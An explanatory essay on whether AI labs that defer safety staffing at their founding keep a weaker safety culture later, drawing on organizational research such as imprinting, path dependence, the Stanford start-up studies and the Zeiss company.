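# Does deferring safety work at an AI lab's founding lock in its later culture?

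## What deferring safety means and how a founding choice could last

An AI lab is a company or research group that builds general-purpose AI systems. Its safety function is the people, budget, procedures and decision rights it assigns to preventing harm from those systems. Some labs had safety researchers or written commitments from the start, while others added them after they had products, investors and a habit of working fast. Suppose one lab hires its first safety staff in its first month, and another, with similar money and talent, does so three years in. Once the two teams are the same size, the late lab may have caught up completely, or it may have formed a safety culture in those three years that the new team cannot change. A safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that decide what people do when safety conflicts with other goals.

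Nobody has measured which of these happens in AI labs. Since the 1960s, sociologists have asked the more general question of whether an organization keeps its founding character after the reasons for it have gone. They developed their concepts by studying construction firms, college fraternities and technology start-ups, so applying those concepts to AI labs is reasoning by analogy.

### Kinds of deferral

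Deferral means leaving a safety function absent, understaffed or without authority at the start, with the intention or expectation of building it later. This covers very different situations. At one lab, safety may be nobody's job. Another may employ a dozen safety researchers who test models and publish papers but cannot delay a release that the product team wants. These researchers lack authority to stop, which is the right to halt or delay work without the consent of those who want it to proceed. Although the second lab has far more safety staff, the two may behave alike when a launch is disputed.

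A lab can also have principles without procedures. It may promise caution in its charter but have no document that specifies which tests a model must pass, who reads the results or what happens after a bad one. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a formal policy or office that exists but does not govern daily work. Principles take little effort to write in the first month, so dating such a lab's safety work by its documents gives an earlier start than dating it by its practice.

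Finally, founders may wait on purpose because they think present systems are too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones, and plan to start when there is something worth studying. An outsider can at least check a plan like this, since it needs a trigger, money set aside for when the trigger comes, and somebody to watch for it. If nobody is watching, the plan is hard to distinguish from having no plan. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued for years against heavy early spending on AI risk, accepted in a comment on the forum post *Some Disjunctive Reasons for Urgency on AI Risk* that a few people should track any problem that will eventually need work, so that they can warn the rest.

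### The case for waiting

Hanson made the fullest case for patience in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He argues that people have usually gained control of past systems by knowing in detail how they did concrete tasks, and that nobody has this knowledge far in advance. Safety work done too early may therefore aim at the wrong kind of system, while money invested in the meantime grows and pays for more analysis later. A critical reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organizations and weapons.

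A founder could also argue that deferring safety helps the lab survive. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote of a "liability of newness", which the podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Social Structure & Organizations*, summarizes as the tendency of new forms of organization to fail unless they can get people inside and outside to understand and accept their structures. A lab that fails in its second year has no influence on how anyone builds AI, so perhaps the early hires should be the people who keep it alive. Stinchcombe did not apply the idea to safety staff. The argument is weaker against hiring a few of them, because their salaries will rarely bankrupt a company that raises large sums for computing power. It is stronger against an unusual structure that lets a safety team block the only product, which might cause the company to fail. The argument also assumes that a surviving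 lab will still want to use its influence for safety, which is the point in question.

Hanson allows for exceptions. The best known is "foom", a sudden leap in which an AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability with little warning. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he called this scenario the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now, though he thought it much less likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky did. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* treats the scenario as central to the disagreement, which makes sense because such a leap would leave no time to act once people could see the problem in detail.

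A less dramatic exception matters more for labs. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the benefits of saving resources have to be weighed against any "especially early choice point". The founding of a company could be such a point. A lab can save money in its first three years and spend it in the fourth, but by then the chance to shape the lab while it has ten employees may be gone. Hanson was discussing how society should spend its resources, and his calculation doesn't include that loss.

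The technology scholar David Collingridge described the same dilemma for regulators. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. The paper adds that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. For a lab, that would mean starting with a small safety function that has room to grow.

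The argument for waiting has also weakened over time on its own terms. Hanson's comment on the forum post assumed that artificial general intelligence "isn't remotely close", and his broader case relied on the lack of fielded systems to learn from. A lab founded in 2015 could cite that lack, but one founded today has capable systems to study from its first week.

### Imprinting

The idea that a founding could be a special moment comes from the study of birds. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described imprinting, in which newly hatched goslings follow the first suitable moving thing they see, even Lorenz himself, and keep following it. *Back to Basics*, a re-examination of how imprinting influenced theories of human attachment, reports that researchers first described the process as irreversible and limited to a brief critical period, about 13 to 16 hours after hatching for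 ducklings.

Stinchcombe brought a similar idea into sociology in his 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, though he did not use the word imprinting. In the reprinted version, *Social Structure and the Founding of Organizations* (2010), he argues that organizations of the same type, founded in the same period, resemble each other long afterwards because founders can only use the ways of organizing people that exist in their day. Types of organization therefore appear in bursts, when they first become possible, and their basic structure then stays fairly stable.

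Stinchcombe's example is urban construction, which still relies on specialized craftsmen, single-craft subcontractors, craft unions, and a contract between builder and client. European cities developed this arrangement before the industrial revolution, when they already had dense settlement, guild-like bodies that trained workers outside the family, enforceable contracts, and wage labourers free to move from job to job. Factories later changed how most other goods were made, but building kept its craft form. Stinchcombe argued that this form lasted both because tradition and vested interests protected it and because it suited the work. An observer cannot tell from a structure's survival alone which of these reasons applies.

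Later researchers shifted from studying whole industries to studying single companies and tightened the definition of imprinting. In *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013) set three conditions. The organization must go through a brief sensitive period, a transition when it is unusually easy to shape. It must take on features of its surroundings during that period, and those features must persist after the surroundings have changed considerably. Founding is the standard sensitive period, though a merger or a stock listing may be another.

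The third condition is the hardest for an AI lab to meet. Suppose a lab's founders are short of money, racing a larger rival, and surrounded by investors who reward fast releases, and they give nobody the authority to stop a release. Five years later the lab is rich, regulators are watching it, and its customers ask for safety evidence. If still nobody has that authority, imprinting is a possible explanation. But if the lab still faces the same race and the same investor demands, the lack of change doesn't meet the definition of imprinting.

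Researchers have not always kept to such a strict standard. *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015), a systematic review of 119 imprinting studies, found that theory and evidence had become so fragmented that they obscured what imprinting is, where it comes from and how it works.

Later research on birds also makes the imprinting metaphor less fatalistic. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment in which chicks saw a green ball first and a blue one later, or the reverse. They quickly came to prefer the first ball, but long exposure to the second reversed the preference. A later experiment found the same reversal, but the original preference could return after the chicks had spent three days alone. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that chicks trained on an object for 15 minutes preferred it about as much the next day as chicks trained for an hour, so long as they had met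 nothing new. Meeting an unfamiliar object in between weakened the preference, but less so in chicks that had trained longer. By analogy, two labs could look equally committed to safety, or equally careless of it, until something disturbs them, though research on birds is not evidence about companies.

### The founder effect

A second biological term, the founder effect, suggests a different way a founding choice could last. In population genetics, it means the loss of genetic variety that occurs when a few individuals start a new population. The biologist Ernst Mayr set it out fully in 1942. If a handful of birds reach an island, they carry only part of the genetic variety of the population they left, and their descendants may look quite different from it. This difference can arise purely by chance, without the traits that became common having been useful to the birds.

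Applied to organizations, the founder effect is the lasting influence of the first members on who joins and how the organization works. The first ten employees of a lab recommend former colleagues, interview candidates and decide what a good candidate looks like. If none of them has worked on safety, they know few people who have, and may not recognize a strong safety candidate. This could happen without any hostility to safety, because of who was available when the lab started hiring. The analogy is imperfect because an island population stays distinct when few newcomers arrive, whereas a lab can hire fifty outsiders in a quarter if its managers choose to.

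### Path dependence

Imprinting is easy to confuse with path dependence, in which early events set off a process that narrows later choices. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, divide the process into three phases. In the first, the organization has wide but not unlimited choice, and some decision turns out to trigger self-reinforcing feedback. In the second, each repetition of that decision makes the next more attractive, and alternatives drop away. In the third, the organization is locked in and keeps repeating the pattern even when better options exist.

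An imprinted pattern is already present at the founding and then persists, whereas a path takes a recognizable shape only through later events. The event that triggers a path may be small or large, and people may intend it, but nobody can know at the time where the process will end. Sydow and colleagues point out that Matsushita acted deliberately when it made an agreement with the major Hollywood studios, which became the crucial step in the VHS video format's victory over Sony's technically superior Beta.

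Sydow and colleagues describe coordination effects as one of the mechanisms that reinforce a path. A rule becomes more useful as more people follow it, because each can predict what the others will do. Suppose a lab has no safety staff in its first year because its preferred candidate turned the job down. Engineers set up a release process with no review step. Sales staff promise dates that assume that process, and managers award bonuses for meeting them. By the third year, adding a two-week safety review would disrupt everyone's work, even though nobody ever decided against having one. Sydow and colleagues cite similar cases from other industries, in which people recognized a new challenge and tried to change but failed because their routines fitted together too well.

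Deferring safety work may be better described as path dependence than as imprinting. The habits that form without a safety team can last, whereas the team's absence is not in itself a feature that a lab can copy from its surroundings. The distinction affects how much a lab can gain by acting later. If founders imprint their attitudes on a lab in its first months, a safety team that arrives in the second year is already late. But if the trouble comes from routines that build on each other, every further year of delay makes the problem worse, and a lab that is eighteen months old still has much to gain by acting.

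### Strong lock-in, weak lock-in and continuity

Lock-in means that an early choice persists after its original causes are gone and is hard to reverse. It ranges from weak, where reversal is possible but difficult, to strong, where reversal is nearly impossible. The usual example of strong lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists, manufacturers and schools all use because the others do. None of them can replace it alone.

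Companies are more likely to show the weak kind of lock-in. Sydow and colleagues call organizational lock-in "a matter of degree" and compare it to a corridor, within which people still have some room to vary what they do. Unlike a market, a company also has a hierarchy whose leaders can order a change. A lab's chief executive can immediately give a safety team authority to stop launches. The lab then has to deal with missed launch dates, computing time taken from other teams, senior engineers who resign, and perhaps months in which people find ways around the new rule. Whether the order survives these problems is a better measure of lock-in than whether anyone can issue it.

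A practice can persist without being locked in. A lab may have had no safety review for six years because nobody proposed one, and if a proposal would pass easily, the lab is not locked in. An observer cannot distinguish this from lock-in by the six unchanged years alone, and has to look for an attempt to reverse the practice and how hard it was.

Sydow and colleagues add that lock-in is at least potentially inefficient, and that whether something counts as inefficient depends on whose standard one applies. At an AI lab, a release process without safety review may serve shareholders well for years while exposing the public to risk, so people inside the lab may see no need to change it.

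### Other reasons a lab might stay the same

Suppose a lab has no safety staff in its first three years and still gives safety little weight after ten years. Imprinting would explain this, but so would several more ordinary facts.

A decision against safety staff may persist only because the founder who made it is still in charge and still holds the same opinion. While the founder runs the lab, its behaviour looks the same as it would if the decision had left an imprint on the lab's culture. After the founder leaves, an imprint should last, but the effect of the founder's opinion should fade once a successor has had time to reorganize. Researchers at Stanford who followed Silicon Valley start-ups did report founding patterns that survived the founder's departure.

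A lab may also keep deferring safety because competition is as strong in its tenth year as in its first. Comparing labs that began differently but compete in the same market can test this explanation. The labs should grow alike if competition explains their conduct, but stay different if founding conditions matter. A single lab can also provide evidence when pressure eases, whether because a law binds all its rivals at once or because the race slows for some other reason. If its safety work soon improved, that would suggest pressure was the cause.

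Engineers who like to ship quickly apply to labs known for speed, and cautious ones go elsewhere, so a lab's staff may share an outlook that the lab did not create. Testing this would require recording people's views when they arrive and again two years later. If they arrive with the shared outlook and keep it, that would indicate self-selection. If they arrive with mixed views and drift toward the lab's habits, the lab is shaping them. This test can't fully separate self-selection from the founder effect, which works partly through who applies. For example, an engineer who stays away because of the reputation the first employees gave a lab is responding to the founders' influence, but one who joins for this year's salary is not.

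The last alternative is the one Stinchcombe raised about builders, that the old arrangement still suits the work. Managers who have little safety review might choose the same again if they were starting now. We can test this by looking at new labs. If founders entering the same market today set up the same arrangement, present conditions are enough to explain it. An old lab that keeps an arrangement no new lab would choose is a much better candidate for imprinting or lock-in.

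## What studies of start-ups found about founders' plans

The most detailed evidence on whether a founder's plan outlasts the founder comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994. Its researchers asked the founders of young Silicon Valley technology firms how they had meant to run their companies, asked the current chief executives a parallel question, and tracked the firms until 2001. None of the questions concerned safety. The project is useful because it measured founders' ideas, which earlier researchers had mostly inferred, and recorded what happened to firms that abandoned those ideas.

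### The firms and the interviews

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report that in 1994 they used two commercial directories to find 676 technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had more than ten employees. They wrote to 250, and 109 agreed to take part. They also approached another 126 firms, some too new for the directories, and 64 of these joined. The 173 firms worked mainly on computers, software, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology, and were typically six years old. More than half of the firms they approached did not take part, and a start-up that collapsed before it had ten employees could not have been in the sample.

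Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, describes interviews of about an hour in which founders explained why they had started the company and how they had put the team together. The interviewer then asked whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when they founded the company. Chief executives were asked whether they had one now. A founding blueprint here means the founders' idea of how people will be chosen, motivated and coordinated.

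The researchers found that the answers in the transcripts differed along three dimensions. Attachment is what keeps employees at the firm, which could be interesting work, a family-like bond that the researchers labelled love, or money. Selection is what the firm looks for in a recruit, which could be skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with its values. Control is how the firm coordinates work, which could be through peers and a shared culture, professional norms, formal procedures, or close supervision by a boss.

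These options allow 36 combinations, but 57% of the 154 founding plans that Burton could classify fell into just five. Most of the others differed from one of the five on a single dimension. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, later compared founders' and chief executives' answers at 156 firms, with these results:

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Firms founded on it | Firms where the chief executive still held it |
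|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

The engineering blueprint was common partly because of how the researchers handled unclear answers. Two of them coded each transcript separately, and when a founder gave no clear priority, they recorded work, skills and peer control, which make up the engineering blueprint. This rule may also have made some firms look more stable than they were, because a founder and a chief executive who both gave vague answers would receive the same code.

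### How often the blueprints survived

In 94 of the 156 firms, or 60%, the founder's plan and the chief executive's plan fell into the same category. By another count in the same article, 49% of firms had changed their plan. The two figures add up to more than 100%, probably because a firm could move from one unclassified plan to another and stay in the "unclassified" category. On either count, change was common within the first decade.

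Change was much more common under a chief executive who was not a founder. Baron and colleagues report that 64.3% of firms still run by a founder had changed none of the three dimensions, compared with 23.6% of firms run by a non-founder. Among the firms that also supplied usable data on staff turnover, the shares were 57% and 23%. In that smaller group, 12% of firms run by a founder had changed at least two dimensions, compared with 40% of those run by a non-founder.

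These figures suggest that much of the apparent persistence of a founding plan comes from the founder still being there. They do not prove that the founder's departure causes the change, because a board that wants a different kind of company may replace the founder to get one. In some founder-led firms, the same person may also have described both the original plan and the current one, and people often remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

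The firms' administrative staffing is better evidence for an imprint. *Building the iron cage* (Baron and colleagues, 1999) examined how many managers and administrators young firms had. The founder's blueprint strongly predicted this number at the time of the interviews, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If founders' plans mattered only while a like-minded person was in charge, the current chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor. The result suggests that a founder's early assumptions can remain in a firm's structure after its leader has stopped holding them.

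The finding closest to the question of safety staff concerns human resources. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) analysed 100 of the firms and found that the founder's blueprint for managing people shaped how soon a firm appointed its first full-time human resources manager, as well as which personnel policies it adopted and when. It is reasonable to guess that a founder's ideas about risk affect when a lab hires its first safety specialist, but the project has no data on that.

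### What changing a blueprint cost

A plan can also survive because changing it disrupts the firm. Baron and colleagues looked for this disruption in staff turnover, using yearly figures that 101 firms supplied for 1991 to 1995. On average, 13% of employees left each year. Because a few firms had very high turnover, the researchers analysed the square root of the rate, which rose by 0.66 for each dimension of the blueprint that had changed.

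The article converts this into a difference of 3.92 percentage points between a firm that changed all three dimensions and one that changed none. That figure is too low because it is the square of the increase alone, without the starting level. Including the regression's constant of 2.594 gives predicted turnover of (2.594)², or about 7% a year, for a firm that changed none and (2.594 + 3 × 0.66)², or about 21%, for one that changed all three. The gap is about 14 points. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the firm's age, size, industry, venture funding and original blueprint.

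Turnover also rose when a firm changed its chief executive, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the blueprint. Employees seem to have reacted more to the new way of running the company than to the new leader.

The researchers had no direct record of who left, so they examined how long the remaining employees had worked at each firm. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher. These differences held after the researchers allowed for recent turnover. The pattern fitted better with what they called "old guard disenchantment" than with new recruits leaving because the firm no longer matched its reputation. They described this analysis as exploratory.

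Baron and colleagues calculate that a firm with 13% annual turnover keeps 43% of an original group of employees after six years, while a firm with 26% turnover keeps only 16%. High turnover makes a change of plan painful, but it also removes many of the people who remember the old plan.

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms, of which 28 failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished without a trace, or was sold in what industry commentators described as a rescue or a disposal of assets. They estimated the hazard of failure, which is roughly the chance that a surviving firm fails in the next month. Firms that had changed their blueprint but had not hired an outside chief executive had about 3.3 times the hazard of comparable firms that had done neither, and firms that had done both had about 3.1 times the hazard. Hiring an outsider while keeping the blueprint made no detectable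 difference.

These estimates are rough because there were only 28 failures. The article's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times for the effect of changing the blueprint alone. The interval for hiring an outsider alone is about 0.2 to 5 times, partly because only 18 firms did this. The data therefore give fair support to the claim that changing the blueprint was dangerous, but much weaker support to the claim that changing the chief executive was safe.

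Other measures of success gave mixed results. Changing the blueprint had no significant effect on whether a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, market value grew about 5% more slowly per month if the firm had changed its blueprint without bringing in an outsider. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that such firms had valuations nearly six times lower. That number comes from compounding the monthly difference over three years, so a small error in the monthly estimate would change it a lot.

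Hannan and colleagues measured the blueprint changes before the failures happened, so failure cannot have caused the changes. Financial trouble could still have caused both the changes and the failures. Rigoglioso reports that firms sometimes moved to tighter controls because investors pressed them to, particularly when money was short, and a firm short of money is more likely to fail however it treats its employees. The researchers accounted for revenue and venture funding, and the earlier turnover result held after accounting for downsizing and for financial or legal turmoil, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

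### How a plan persists

Hiring is one way a founder's plan can outlast any particular employee. The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply where they expect to fit, managers choose the applicants who seem to fit, and recruits who turn out not to fit tend to leave. After several rounds, the staff may share the founders' outlook even if nobody has taught it to them.

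The Stanford data support parts of this cycle. Founders with a commitment blueprint hired for fit, and the long-serving staff who left after a change of blueprint seem to have been people who joined under the old one. Baron and colleagues also expected later turnover to be lower when the first chief executive stayed longer, because there would be more time to filter out people who did not fit. They found such an effect, but it became statistically insignificant once they accounted for changes in the blueprint.

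Kim (2020) provides separate evidence that choosing one's employer matters. Using US Census data on employees, Kim compared technology firms' regular hires with people who joined because the firm bought their start-up. The acquired employees, most of whom had no say in the sale, left at higher rates, partly because the organizations were a poor match. An AI lab that bought a small safety company to make up for lost time might have the same trouble keeping the acquired staff. Kim also found that firms making repeated acquisitions learned to keep more of these people, so the problem need not be permanent.

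Routines also persist because they depend on one another. Baron and colleagues argue in *The Road Taken* that employment practices work best in sets. A firm that spends heavily on training gains more from screening applicants carefully and giving people reasons to stay, because each departure wastes the training. Dropping one of these practices makes the others less worthwhile. A consistent set is also easier for employees to learn, since every practice reflects the same expectations.

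The same reasoning applies to differences between departments. An arrangement that suits one group may cause resentment if it departs from how the firm treats everyone else. Baron and colleagues, citing earlier work on personnel management, note that the pressure for uniform treatment is strongest where tasks are closely connected, staff come from similar backgrounds, and the firm has a strong common culture. Many AI labs probably fit this description. Colleagues would notice a safety team with its own deadlines, measures of success and right to interrupt other people's work as an exception, even if each of its rules made sense.

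Employees' expectations can also keep a plan in place. People accept a job partly on an understanding, much of it unwritten, of how the firm will treat them. In star firms, founders often recruited the leading scientists through personal connections, and in commitment firms the founder was the central figure in something like a family. Employees may see a change in these arrangements as a broken promise. Baron and colleagues compare this to American health care organizations that began to evaluate and reward doctors by how many patients they saw. This clashed with what doctors believed their job was, and some responded by forming unions.

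Changing a firm's blueprint might be harder for the founder than for a successor. Among the firms that went public, the monthly loss of growth after a change was about 5% where no outside chief executive had arrived and about 3% where one had. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the person who made the original understanding breaks it. Turnover showed a similar pattern, but that result was not statistically significant, and the two groups failed at almost equal rates. The study therefore offers only thin evidence that a founder who deferred safety and later tries to reverse the decision might meet more resentment than a newcomer would.

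### A longer record: the Zeiss company

The Stanford firms were too young to show whether a founding plan can last for generations. Becker's *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, a recent article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, uses company archives to follow the German optical manufacturer Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Its founder, Carl Zeiss, wanted to make microscopes with high precision and to design them by scientific calculation instead of trial and error. His partner Ernst Abbe, a physicist who joined in 1866, worked out the theory that made such calculation possible.

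According to Becker, Zeiss's and Abbe's ideas became lasting features of the company through early decisions, teaching, role modelling and formal rules. Zeiss chose his first employee for his sense of precision, and that employee went on to train others. On one round of the workshop, Zeiss took a hammer to a worker's microscope stands because they were not good enough. Abbe set up separate offices for calculation and technical drawing, and questioned one of his future successors for two hours a day over two years. He also transferred the firm to a foundation whose statutes required at least one scientific expert on the management board.

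These features survived severe disruption. In 1945 the United States Army moved 77 of the most important staff from Jena to the American occupation zone, where they started a separate West German firm. Its managers again set up calculation and drawing offices and gave the heads of product departments the same broad responsibilities as before the war. The staff could rebuild the old company's structure from experience.

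Zeiss is one firm, and Becker chose it partly because its features were known to have lasted, so the case can show how persistence works but not how often it occurs. Precision and scientific design also remained commercially valuable to an optical company, so its managers might have chosen them again without any influence from the founders.

Abbe arrived twenty years after the company's founding, which is the most relevant detail for a lab that defers safety. Becker argues that he could still shape the company because it was in a second sensitive period, as it changed from a craft workshop into a science-based manufacturer. Between 1872 and 1889 the workforce grew from fewer than 40 to more than 350. Abbe also had unusual power because he became a co-owner in 1876 and took over the leadership when Zeiss died in 1888. A safety researcher who joins a growing lab without comparable authority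 is in a much weaker position to shape its culture.

### From start-ups to AI labs

The Stanford results have weaknesses even as evidence about start-ups. Founders described their original plans years later and may have adjusted their accounts to fit what the company became. The administrative staffing result counts against this to some extent, because if founders had done so, current chief executives' descriptions should have matched the present company better than they did. Some founders also admitted that their first plans had been naive. Baron and colleagues nevertheless call their findings "suggestive, not definitive".

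The researchers also did not know when each blueprint had changed, so some of the turnover they measured may have come before the change, and managers may have changed the blueprint to stop people leaving. They searched their transcripts and found many complaints that cultural change had been divisive, but no case in which someone had changed the culture because of turnover. The later study of failures avoids part of this problem because it examined events that came after the interviews.

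Another limitation is that the researchers coded what founders and chief executives had in mind, which may differ from what their firms did. A founder could describe the company as a family but run it with strict discipline. A lab's safety principles may likewise differ from what it does.

None of these studies tested whether founders' ideas about safety persist in the same way as their ideas about employment, so applying the results to AI labs means assuming that they do. The two kinds of ideas overlap most on the dimension of control. A lab that has relied on engineers to check each other's work moves toward formal procedures when it gives a safety team authority to stop a release. Engineers who joined because they could decide such things among themselves would probably see this as a change in the terms of their job.

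Hannan and colleagues expect serious disruption only when a change affects what members think the organization fundamentally is. Their example is a university, which can replace its textbooks every year but would struggle to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training. They add that companies regularly change their products and senior leaders without losing their identity. If a lab's employees see safety testing as one more engineering task, adding it late could cause little disruption. The amount of disruption would then depend on how much the new safety function changes other people's work, and a team that only publishes research would be far easier to add than one that can block a launch.

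The lab's original blueprint could matter too. Twelve of the 49 firms that started with the engineering blueprint became bureaucracies, the most common move between any two of the five types. In the turnover study, firms that became bureaucracies from an engineering or unclassified plan lost somewhat more staff than firms that changed nothing, but the difference was only marginally significant. This would be mildly encouraging for an engineering-style lab that wants to add formal safety rules. But a lab that recruits elite researchers and leaves them to work independently fits the star blueprint better, which Baron and colleagues trace to academic science. They found signs that abandoning the star blueprint was especially disruptive, though only one star firm in their turnover data became a bureaucracy.

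The data give little evidence that founders can avoid these problems by starting without a definite plan and choosing one later. Firms that moved from an unclassified plan to the engineering blueprint had higher turnover than firms that kept an unclassified plan, although only five firms made the move.

Firms that started as bureaucracies and remained so had low turnover, which surprised the researchers because Silicon Valley employees were thought to dislike bureaucracy. The researchers suspected that these founders had expected to grow and had hired people who were ready for it. One such founder, who had worked at large technology companies, began her time as chief executive by writing an employee handbook, and she introduced written performance reviews in the first year. She deferred hiring a human resources specialist, but had already decided to hire one when the company reached 50 employees.

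## What happens to functions a company lacked at its start

One chief executive decided to wait until her company had 50 employees before hiring a human resources specialist. Other founders leave a function out without deciding when to add it. According to what researchers call the life-cycle view, this hardly matters, because a growing company runs into problems its founders cannot handle and hires people who can. If so, a lab that defers safety work risks problems in the meantime but has no lasting handicap. Studies of ordinary business departments give reasons to doubt this view, though none of them looked at safety staff.

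### Adding a missing department

In *Founding the Future*, Beckman and Burton (2008) tested the life-cycle view against path dependence. They followed the senior management teams of firms in the Stanford project from founding towards a stock listing. They distinguished a team's experience, meaning the kinds of work its members had done in earlier jobs, such as finance, marketing or engineering, from the firm's structure, meaning the set of positions it had created. For example, a start-up whose vice president of marketing has only worked as an engineer has the marketing position but lacks the marketing experience.

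Beckman and Burton found that the founders' experience and a firm's first positions both predicted what its senior team looked like later, which suggests that growth alone does not fill early gaps. Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding expertise they lacked, and firms that began with few kinds of position had trouble building a full set.

The founder effect could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. A firm that sells one component to three customers may never need a marketing department. Founders who recruit a broad team at the start may have better connections or more money, which would also help them hire later. The study also recorded who was on the senior team, which doesn't show how much influence each person had.

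By analogy, an AI lab could create a safety position without gaining the expertise, for example by promoting a trusted engineer to head of safety. It could also hire an expert in testing dangerous systems as an ordinary researcher, which would leave nobody with the job of using that expertise. Safety may also be harder to add than finance. Investors and auditors expect a company to have someone in charge of its accounts and ask who it is, but until recently few outsiders asked labs who was in charge of safety.

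### The first person in the job

In 2007 Burton and Beckman proposed that the first person to hold a position at a firm leaves an imprint on it, so that the firm comes to expect later holders to have a similar background. They compared each successor with the first holder and with the kind of person who usually does that job at other firms, then looked at how quickly successors left.

Turnover was lowest among successors whose backgrounds matched both the first holder's and the industry's norms for the job. Successors who resembled the first holder also had lower turnover even when their background was unusual for the job. For example, if a firm's first head of sales was a chemist, a second chemist might last longer than the industry's norms would suggest, because the firm has come to treat the job as one for chemists. Burton and Beckman concluded that the firm's own history mattered more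 than those norms.

This explanation makes sense, since the first person in a job settles many of its duties and colleagues learn what to bring to that person. A successor with conventional qualifications may find that the work doesn't match the title. The turnover figures alone don't show whether successors resigned in frustration or their managers pushed them out.

For a lab that has deferred safety, this finding is partly encouraging, because nobody has yet shaped the position. Who holds it first may matter as much as when it is created. If the lab hires a researcher who likes to publish, the job may become one of research and advice. Two years later the lab might bring in an aviation safety engineer to run release reviews. The engineer would be well qualified for that, but would work with colleagues who expect papers.

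### Whether early departments keep their power

A department can exist for decades and still have little influence. In a 1989 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Boeker studied how departments gain and keep power, using semiconductor companies from 1958 to 1985. One theory holds that power goes to whichever department handles the company's most urgent problem, so manufacturing should gain influence when production is the bottleneck and lose it when customers become scarce. Boeker argued that history also matters, because a department that was important at the founding can keep more influence than its current usefulness would justify. Its people already hold senior posts and have shaped how the company makes decisions.

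Research on university budgets suggests how such an advantage could maintain itself. At one American university, researchers found that more powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after allowing for workload, national rank and number of faculty. A larger budget pays for more staff and more visible work, which could bring more power. A department created later has to compete for money with departments that already have this advantage.

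Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, give a more hopeful account for functions added late. They argue that a department's power comes from its place in the organization's workflow, not from bargaining between pairs of departments. On this view, a safety team that only writes reports has little power, however good the reports are. The same team would have much more if engineers could not deploy a model until it had signed a test result.

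### Where authority comes from

The most important budget at an AI lab is often computing time. A safety team with its own allocation can test a model whenever it wants, while one that has to ask the product group for time will probably get it when that group is least busy, which is rarely just before a launch. Separate funding also lets the team investigate problems that nobody else wants investigated.

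The way a company measures success can weaken a safety team even if the team has a generous budget. Product teams can point to users, revenue or test scores, but a safety team's best result may be an accident that never happens. When managers ask what the safety team has achieved, it may be tempted to cite something they already value, such as how quickly it approves releases. Reporting approval times every quarter then gives the team a reason to shorten them.

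A safety lead who attends the meeting that sets the release date can say that testing will take three weeks, and the others can plan around it. If the lead hears the date afterwards, asking for those three weeks means asking for a delay. By that time the sales staff may have promised the date to customers, and the lead would then have to justify breaking that promise.

In each case, the function added late gains authority only if someone else gives it up. A head of product who used to choose launch dates alone would now need another person's agreement. Mikes studied this kind of negotiation among risk specialists in banks, using two detailed case studies and 53 further interviews at five other banks. She calls it boundary-work, a term for how experts argue over where their field begins and ends. The specialists sometimes tried to expand their authority and responsibility and sometimes to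 limit them. A specialist might well refuse responsibility for a danger that nobody can measure, since whoever accepts it will probably take the blame.

In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners". New regulations had given their departments more rules to enforce, while corporate governance guidelines encouraged them to help with business decisions. Each role has a drawback for a newcomer. Colleagues may invite a helpful partner to meetings early, but someone who has helped design a plan will find it awkward to reject. An enforcer can reject it more easily, but colleagues have less reason to share the plan while it is still easy to change.

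### Offices that exist on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why an organization might create an office and then carry on as before. Outsiders such as lawmakers, investors and customers can rarely watch the daily work, so they judge an organization by whether it has the departments and policies expected of a responsible one. These structures bring in money and trust, but following them closely can slow the work or conflict with it. Managers can avoid the conflict by decoupling the structures from the work. They keep the structures for outsiders to see, leave their goals vague, and avoid inspecting the work too closely.

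Schools were one of their examples. A school system may keep exact records of which teachers hold certificates and which courses pupils have completed, while hardly anyone checks what happens in the classroom. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The administrators may believe in the records, and the teachers may teach well.

Safety functions added late are vulnerable to decoupling because a lab often creates them in response to outside pressure, after it has learned to release products without them. Starting early does not prevent this, however. Burton notes that new firms lack a reputation or track record and so depend on outsiders for resources and legitimacy, which may make them especially receptive to outside ideas of how a firm should look. A lab could therefore set up a safety team in its first month mainly to attract donors or idealistic recruits.

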